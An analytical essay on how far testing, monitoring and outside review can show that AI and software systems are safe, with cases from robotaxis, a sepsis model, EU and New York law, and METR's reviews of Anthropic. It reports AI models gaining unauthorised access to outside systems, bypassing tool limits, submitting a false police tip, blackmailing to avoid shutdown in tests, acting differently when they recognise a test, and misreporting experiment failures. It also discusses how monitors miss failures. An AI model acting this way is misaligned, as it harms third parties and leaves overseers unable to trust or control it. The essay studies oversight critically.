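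On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026), several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

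These incidents would not have changed the crash figures, because none involved a crash. Even if such closures did cause crashes, the average might barely change. If they made up one mile in every 1,000, and Waymo's cars were 100 times as likely to have an injury crash there as elsewhere, the company's overall injury crash rate would rise by about 10%, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to about 80%. The hundredfold higher risk at closures would matter much more than the average to a construction crew working behind the barriers.

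The miles driven by a fleet of self-driving cars are not fully independent because, unlike human drivers, cars running the same software may all make the same mistake. A chatbot can similarly fail every rewording of a prompt. A regulator therefore needs results for particular situations, as well as reports of near misses.

### What an update does to old evidence

Waymo drove its 271 million miles with successive software versions. By the end of November it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Any software fix will create another version.

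Miles driven before an update are still evidence about the new version, because most of the software may be the same. But nobody knows how much each old mile should count. If a regulator counted each one as a tenth of a mile, the record would shrink to 27 million miles, which is still plenty for judging injuries but far too little for judging deaths. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount. They cite data showing that in large programs that had already been fixed many times, the next fix was as likely to do harm as good.

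The time needed to collect enough new miles after a software update depends on how common the outcome is. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* that the company was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At the rates in the table, its cars would have about three injury crashes a week where human drivers would have about 15. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo could probably tell within about a week, after about a dozen additional injury crashes. It might take a month to notice that the injury rate had doubled. Driving the 275 million miles needed for a claim about deaths would take about 16 months, by which time Waymo would probably have changed the software again.

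Waymo uses a safety case, rather than accumulated miles, to approve a new version before release. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. The record gives the process some support. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% lower than those of human drivers, so years of updates do not seem to have eroded the advantage. A developer and a regulator could also agree in advance on a plan that sets the tests each update must pass.

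### Claims that testing can support

Testing works best for failures that happen often enough to be counted. The table applies the rule of three to each of five claims, assuming the trials are independent and realistic.

| Claim | Testing needed without a failure | Could a developer do it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | 3,000 conversations | Yes |
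| It does so in fewer than 1 in a million | 3 million conversations | Yes, with a reliable automatic grader |
| A driverless car has no more injuries per mile than human drivers | 3.9 million miles | Yes |
| It has no more deaths per mile | 275 million miles | Only with a very large test fleet |
| A flight computer fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | No |

A low average failure rate is weak evidence that a system will withstand people who are trying to make it fail. If a chatbot complies with one harmful request in 1,000, someone who tries 500 independent wordings has about a 39% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. Even a test by skilled attackers covers only the methods they tried.

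Some claims have no suitable trials, such as the claim that the risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is below the limit Wasil and colleagues proposed. Testers can count how often a model answers a weapon-maker's questions, but not how often those answers would lead to an attack.

When testing cannot support the safety claim that a system depends on, engineers can sometimes redesign the system so that a weaker claim is enough. British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to get it from something other than that software. Similarly, if a separate controller caps an insulin pump's output, the developer of the AI that sets the doses no longer has to prove that the AI will never set a fatal one.

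## Whether tests and monitoring catch the harms that occur

A test with many trials can still mispredict how a system will perform, because patients, users and working conditions may differ from those in the test. Developers and regulators rely on monitoring to catch the failures that tests miss. Hospitals have used prediction software long enough for researchers to check how well early results held up, and AI companies have begun to publish what their own monitoring missed.

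### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis. It is almost certainly the tool in the Blueprint's sepsis example. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time University of Michigan researchers published an independent test.

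*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on data from 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than the company had reported. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

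Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It missed sepsis in well over 1,500 hospital stays. It also raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients (MedCity News, 2021), so only about one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News that the model had "minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

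Epic disputed the study, but both sides' figures may have been right. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, so it had in effect demonstrated a different claim from the one hospitals cared about.

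Results of later tests varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good. An assessor of a Validity Case would look for this problem of external validity, which no single hospital's result could have revealed.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune to their own past patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had already tuned it. To compare the sites, they set the model at each one to catch 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

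| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no reliable score before onset | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and this time the results were fairly close to the AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. But a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan and not at the other three sites, which is why Wong and colleagues want each hospital to test the model on its own patients. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

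These results may still overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would not count as a miss. The alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model's predictions look more accurate. However, sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

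Despite the bad results, Epic counted more than 100 health care organisations still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Training a model on cases like the test

Epic's first model did worse in hospitals than in the company's analysis, partly because the two evaluations measured different things. Chatbot developers can create a similar gap by training a model on cases that resemble the test.

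*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma where an unethical act, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, would serve its goals. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

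Training on scenarios like those in that test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anyone looking only at the test would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had the same weakness. Anthropic trained it on scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate on the test was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained differently.

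Training on conversations the researchers wrote, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, carried over better. These conversations were quite unlike the test, but they improved the score as much as test-like scenarios did with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on the audits. A good test score can therefore reflect a real improvement, but a regulator needs to know what the developer trained the model on. Results on a test the developer has never seen are stronger evidence than results on one it prepared the model for.

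The audits are also tests, and Anthropic designed and ran them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests and similar tests, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety in every situation.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can also behave differently in a test because the prompt shows signs of being a test, such as being unusually tidy or posing a dilemma that looks like a story. Training may have taught the model to be more careful when a prompt has these features, even if the model has no plan to deceive its testers.

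Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. In 1,000 tests, it will mistake about 200 for real situations and do something harmful in about ten of those. The testers will measure a failure rate of about 1%, a fifth of the real rate. Running another 100,000 tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

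Small cues can greatly affect a test's results, and can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the different name made the model more inclined to continue the prompt as fiction, in which AIs often behave badly.

Testers could estimate the size of the problem by copying real tasks, including their clutter and mistakes, and comparing how often a model fails on the copies with how often it fails in use. If the two rates were close, critics would have less reason to dismiss the test results. If the rate in use were several times higher, a regulator should give little weight to a clean test result.

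### Benchmark scores and real work

A model can also perform differently on real work than on a benchmark. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

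Someone who read only the finished report could easily miss one of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes. In a pilot experiment on other models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

The next month, Hong (2026) tested newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

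Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, so they cannot show which model would give better medical advice. But a company choosing a model for a medical product would still learn little from a benchmark tie between two candidates.

### What recalls can and cannot reveal

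Results from before release may not hold afterwards, so it matters a lot whether anyone notices failures. It matters even more if the FDA accepts more uncertainty before release in return for monitoring.

For most medical AI, nobody has directly tested whether patients do better. An August 2026 paper gives the count in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most of these devices reached the market through 510(k), which relies on similarity to an earlier product. Harm to patients would therefore have to be discovered mainly through complaints, injury reports and recalls.

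Two studies have looked for patterns in recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) checked the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for every AI device the agency had cleared. It grouped the devices by the clinical validation their makers had reported (none, a study of past data, or a trial that followed new patients) and compared how long devices in each group went without a recall.

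*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that companies had formally withdrawn few AI devices from the market. Missing information about clinical performance was among the factors most strongly linked to a higher risk of recall. This supports the case for better studies before release, but the link may not be causal, because a company that skips clinical studies may also be careless about other things.

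The number of recalls is a poor measure of harm. The 2025 study counted each pairing of a recall with a device as one event, so a single device could appear several times. Recall counts don't show how many patients each fault affected. A low number could mean that the devices rarely fail or that people rarely notice when they do.

A failure leads to a report only if someone notices that a patient came to harm and suspects the software. Staff will probably do both if a program crashes or displays the wrong patient's scan. They are much less likely to if a sepsis model gives a low score to a patient who is about to become very ill. No alert sounds, and when the patient gets worse, staff record the infection as the cause. The Michigan researchers could find the missed cases because they reviewed the records of every patient, including those for whom the model had raised no alert.

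False alarms are easy to see but so common that nurses are unlikely to report them. Harms can also go unreported outside medicine. A benefit claimant whose payment arrives late may never learn that fraud-detection software caused the delay, and so has no reason to complain about the software.

A low number of reports would be more convincing if hospitals also compared the software's output with the final diagnosis for a random sample of patients each month. Regulators could rely on reports if these checks found about as many serious errors as the reports did, but if the checks found 50 times as many, a device's clean record would be very weak evidence that it is safe.

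### How a 90% detection rate can leave thousands of failures

Chatbot makers can monitor use much more closely than most medical device makers can, because they can use software to check every conversation. To judge how well this works, a regulator needs to know what share of use the monitor covers, what share of the failures in that use it detects, how long detection takes, and whether anyone then stops the harm.

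Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month and fails seriously in one in every 1,000. The developer's monitor detects 90% of the failures in the conversations it covers. These figures are invented.

| | Share | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures in a month | | 10,000 |
| In conversations the monitor covers | 80% | 8,000 |
| Detected | 90% | 7,200 |
| Detected before the harm occurs | 50% | 3,600 |
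| Stopped by the developer's response | 90% | 3,240 |

The developer could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate, but each month it would not stop 6,760 failures and would never learn about 2,800 of them.

If the monitor also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, staff would get about 80,000 false alarms a month on top of the 7,200 real alerts, so only about one alert in 12 would be real. The developer could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more failures, a tradeoff hospitals also face with sepsis alerts.

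### Coverage

The sepsis figures from Michigan show how much gaps in coverage can matter. The model could not give a reliable score before onset in 30% of sepsis cases, mainly because the patient arrived already ill and had no blood count yet. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only 42% of all cases.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Staff had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search would have missed any incidents in tests that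 Anthropic wrongly believed were offline.

That set was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, staff found more tests that had been online. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The first search did not include those tests' transcripts, so it could not have found this incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

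A developer could show how many of its conversations are monitored by comparing the number its monitor processed with an independent count, such as one from billing or network records. A close match should satisfy critics on this point. If a fifth of the conversations were missing from the monitor's count, supporters of monitoring would have to explain what happens in them before quoting a detection rate.

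### Detection rate

Anthropic's wider search also found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence, though not very strong, that the search worked. A search that detects only half of all incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and the company already knew what such incidents looked like.

A larger test would plant failures among real conversations without telling the people who run the monitor. If the monitor detected 180 of 200 planted failures, its detection rate for failures like these would probably be between 85% and 93%. But the staff who write them can include only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

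Reviewers can look for other kinds by reading conversations that the monitor did not flag. In the invented example, the monitor misses 800 failures in about 7.9 million unflagged conversations, or about one in every 10,000, so reviewers who read 300,000 should find about 30. If independent reviewers found 300 instead, the monitor would be missing about 7,900 failures a month, and its real detection rate would be below 50%. Anyone who had accepted weaker evidence before release because of the monitoring should then change their mind. Another AI could do much of the reading, but only if it did not miss the same kinds of failure as the monitor.

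### Delay

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was taking an automated test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages was about the murder and had a form for tips.

The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene and asked the police to get in touch, but the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

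The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip through a public website where people share information about unsolved killings. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Detectives who took it seriously could have spent those two months looking for a witness who did not exist.

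The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

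The company deserves some credit for looking for incidents and publishing what it found. But its account can cover only the incidents it identified, so it can't show how many occurred in total.

Delay in noticing a fault does the most damage when the fault affects many people. If an update to a popular chatbot harmed 300 people a day and the developer took two months to notice, about 18,000 people would have been harmed by then.

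Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. A company with poor monitoring could therefore report a failure months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

The Act also defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A false tip that the police discard would probably not count. Regulators may never hear about such near misses, even though these could be early signs of more serious harm.

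Developers could publish the time from each failure to its detection, and from detection to the first report outside the company. The slowest cases matter as much as the average, because a monitor that usually reacts within seconds may take months to detect an unfamiliar problem. If nearly all serious failures were discovered within a day, including those outsiders found first, the case for releasing systems gradually and monitoring them would be much stronger.

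### A response that stops the harm

The false tip did not mislead any detectives, because the police had marked it as spam and never passed it on for investigation. Anthropic's monitoring was not the reason. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That should prevent similar incidents in those tests, but it came after some had already happened.

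Some monitors can act before harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This should prevent damage from the attempts it catches, but any it misses will still go ahead.

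This works for actions that a monitor can recognise as they happen. It is less useful against harms that build up over many conversations, such as dependence on a chatbot. Blocking can also cause problems when the monitor is wrong. Ending a harmless test wastes some computing time, but cutting off a distressed user in the middle of a conversation could do real harm.

A developer could test how well it responds to failures by planting some and counting how many its staff or software stopped in time. If the monitor detected 90% of the planted failures but the developer stopped only 20%, improving the monitor would do little good until the developer fixed its response.

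Medical alerts rely on busy people to respond to them. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test whether the second version of Epic's sepsis model reduced deaths. A group of hospitals could test this by switching the alerts on in randomly chosen wards and comparing deaths there with deaths in the other wards. If the alerts made no difference, hospitals would have little reason to put up with 21 or more of them for each case of sepsis, however accurate the model's scores were.

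## Who should judge the evidence

Someone has to decide whether a developer's tests, arguments and monitoring are good enough. The developer knows its system best but gains the most from a favourable verdict. An outside evaluator, a government agency or a court could decide instead, though each knows less about the system.

| Judge | Knowledge of the system | Access to evidence | Independence | Power to stop a release |
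|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The most | Complete | None | Complete, if it is willing |
| Evaluator the developer chooses | Expert in testing, but new to the system | Whatever the developer agrees to | Doubtful if it needs the developer's money or goodwill | None, beyond publishing its opinion |
| Government agency | Depends on whom it can hire | Whatever the law lets it demand | Independent of the company, less so of politicians | Depends on the law |
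| Court | Little, so it relies on expert witnesses | Whatever it can order people to hand over | The most | Strong, but someone has to bring a case |

### Developers as their own judges

The European Union's AI Act leaves many of these decisions to the developer. It treats uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking as high-risk, and requires a conformity assessment before sale to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the developer does this check itself for most of these uses. The maker of a hiring tool compares its own documents and quality controls with the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE safety mark on the product.

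European medical device law normally requires the maker of software that reads mammograms to have it assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. The software's mistakes eventually come to light, when a patient turns out to have cancer. A rejected job applicant may never learn that a hiring tool made a mistake, yet nobody outside the company has to check that tool before it goes on sale.

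These duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone tools. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in September, in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, that Brussels had "just agreed to thin out" requirements similar to those OpenAI was requesting in Washington.

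For the largest general-purpose models, by contrast, the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, make the developer restrict or withdraw it. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed reports that Anthropic and OpenAI face formal EU investigations over AI agents that escaped.

American aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates work to the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. An FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down.

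*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of a House of Representatives committee, found that some of these employees knew a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, but had not told the FAA. The pilot had judged the result catastrophic. The employees had knowledge and access that FAA staff lacked, but Boeing paid their salaries. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over who does this work and penalised companies for interfering with them.

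This history matters for AI because some developers want to copy aviation. In Anthropic's essay on AI policy, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a system based on the FAA, in which either a government agency or authorised private organisations would test frontier models. Unlike Boeing's evaluators, private evaluators would not be employees of the developer. But a regulator that relied on them would still need enough expertise of its own to notice when they had missed something.

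### Auditors that companies hire

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use software to screen job candidates to have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor cannot have helped build the software or have a financial interest in the employer or the software's maker. But the employer or the maker still chooses and pays the auditor.

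The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the rate at which the tool selects that group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Federal guidelines generally treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the people the tool selects do the job well.

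*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. Employers make that judgement themselves, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

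*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that New York City's law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so companies and auditors decided for themselves.

The city did little to check compliance. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department in charge had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. This problem arose before any auditor was involved, so better auditors would not have solved it.

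### What an invited evaluator can see

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has seen far more of the evidence than New York's job applicants can. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments.

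The most revealing of these concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supported its case with eight main claims, including that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher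 risk.

This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal version of the report. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. That counts in favour of both organisations. But readers see only the reviews that companies allow, so they cannot infer from a published criticism that no company would suppress one.

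The terms were better the next month for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. It could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. It also thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

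In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that such reviews restrain anyone. Gyges points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself discloses, and that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

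The point about authority is hard to answer. Amodei promised in September to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. A California bill proposed in December would also put auditors inside AI companies. Working alongside a company's staff should help evaluators learn what is going on, but it may also make them reluctant to embarrass people they see every day.

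An evaluator without authority can still be useful. Anthropic discovered its fourth case of a model breaking into another organisation's systems only because staff were gathering transcripts for METR.

### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting its proof

Someone can agree that a risk is low and still find the evidence for that inadequate, because people often believe a conclusion for reasons other than the ones offered to them. Suppose an engineer declares a footbridge safe after inspecting the wrong bridge. A walker might still cross the footbridge because it is only a foot above a shallow stream, but the inspection report is worthless, and nobody should rely on it when the town decides whether to let lorries across.

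The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if the model is capable of causing one, the model is inclined to do so, and the safeguards fail. In this invented example, a developer puts the chances at 1%, 20% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold, which gives a total risk of 0.1%. A reviewer who finds the evidence on inclination and safeguards unconvincing could set both at 100%. The total risk would still be no more than 1%, because the model probably can't cause a catastrophe.

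Now suppose the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough. With the developer's other two figures, the risk would be 5%. A reviewer who does not trust those figures can say only that the risk is below 50%. The reviewer has therefore lost the reason for accepting the developer's conclusion, even though the safeguards are unchanged.

METR (2026) had already reached this kind of split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR accepted the conclusion, partly because of outside evidence that appeared later, but did not think the report adequately supported it. METR's verdicts are not always split this way, but in its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it still thought more analysis would have helped in places, even though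 that report generally represented its evidence clearly.

A judge needs to decide both whether the system is probably safe and whether the developer has shown why. If the system is probably safe but the developer hasn't shown why, the judge could allow the current model but refuse to accept the same argument for a more capable one. A single vote to approve or reject can't record both decisions. Approval would suggest that the developer's evidence was good, while rejection would keep a probably safe model off the market.

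### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes a way to divide up the work of judging the evidence. US law would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These companies would test for dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and publish a risk report at least every six months.

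Within six months of the law's passage, each company would have to begin regularly engaging at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review covering the quality of the evidence, whether the company's redactions were justified, and any disagreement about the level of risk. The company could protect trade secrets but generally could not stop the evaluator from criticising it. These terms are much better than the ones METR had in October.

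Anthropic also recognises the danger of evaluator shopping, in which a company looks for the most lenient reviewer. Suppose five evaluators have a 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 40% chance of wrongly clearing a particular dangerous model. A company that knows this can hire the last one and have a 40% chance of getting the model through. If a regulator assigned one of the five at random, the chance would fall to 16%. If the company could hire all five in secret and publish only the best review, the chance would rise to about 61%, assuming the evaluators err independently.

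Under the proposed framework, government could rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and randomly assign highly rated ones, especially when the stakes are high. Their pay could come from a common fund. To stop companies from secretly shopping for a favourable review, the law would need to make them disclose every review they commission, including any they abandon.

A government agency would enforce the rules. Under one option, it could act in four situations:

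- The company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several restraints on the agency, which lawmakers could combine. One would require the agency to go to court for any remedy. Another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

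That last restriction would give the evaluator most of the power. If the company and its evaluator both thought a model was safe, the agency could not act on its own scientists' belief that the model was dangerous. Government testers sometimes find problems. Anthropic has acknowledged that Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

The four grounds for action also leave out weak evidence, which was the main criticism in METR's October review. An agency with these powers could have objected that METR had too little access. A bold agency might also argue that an inadequate report does not count as a completed one, but a company could fight that in court. So the burden of proof would not fall on the developer.

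Restricting the agency to published findings makes it harder for government officials to use a vague power over "unsafe" models to punish a company they dislike or help its rival. Congress could get much of the same protection by letting the agency act on its own assessment but requiring it to publish its reasons and defend them before a judge.

In October Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

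The word "imminently" could matter more than the numbers. Suppose reviewers thought a model created a one in 20 chance of an attack in the next two years that would kill 10,000 people. That amounts to 500 expected deaths, ten times the bill's figure, but a court might not consider the danger imminent. By the time the danger was imminent, people might already have copies of the model.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training as well as release. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Blocking training would cover dangers that appear before release, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. It would also make judging harder, because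 the judge would have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do.

### The dispute over who runs the tests

OpenAI also wants binding rules. In September its chief global affairs officer called for national requirements based on what models can do. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress for common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting. Developers would also have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place".

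OpenAI disagrees with the White House about which part of government should be in charge of AI evaluations. *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump's June order set up voluntary evaluations of cybersecurity risks led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence. OpenAI wanted mandatory evaluations under civilian agencies. In its blueprint, OpenAI called for one federal institution to lead on frontier AI safety.

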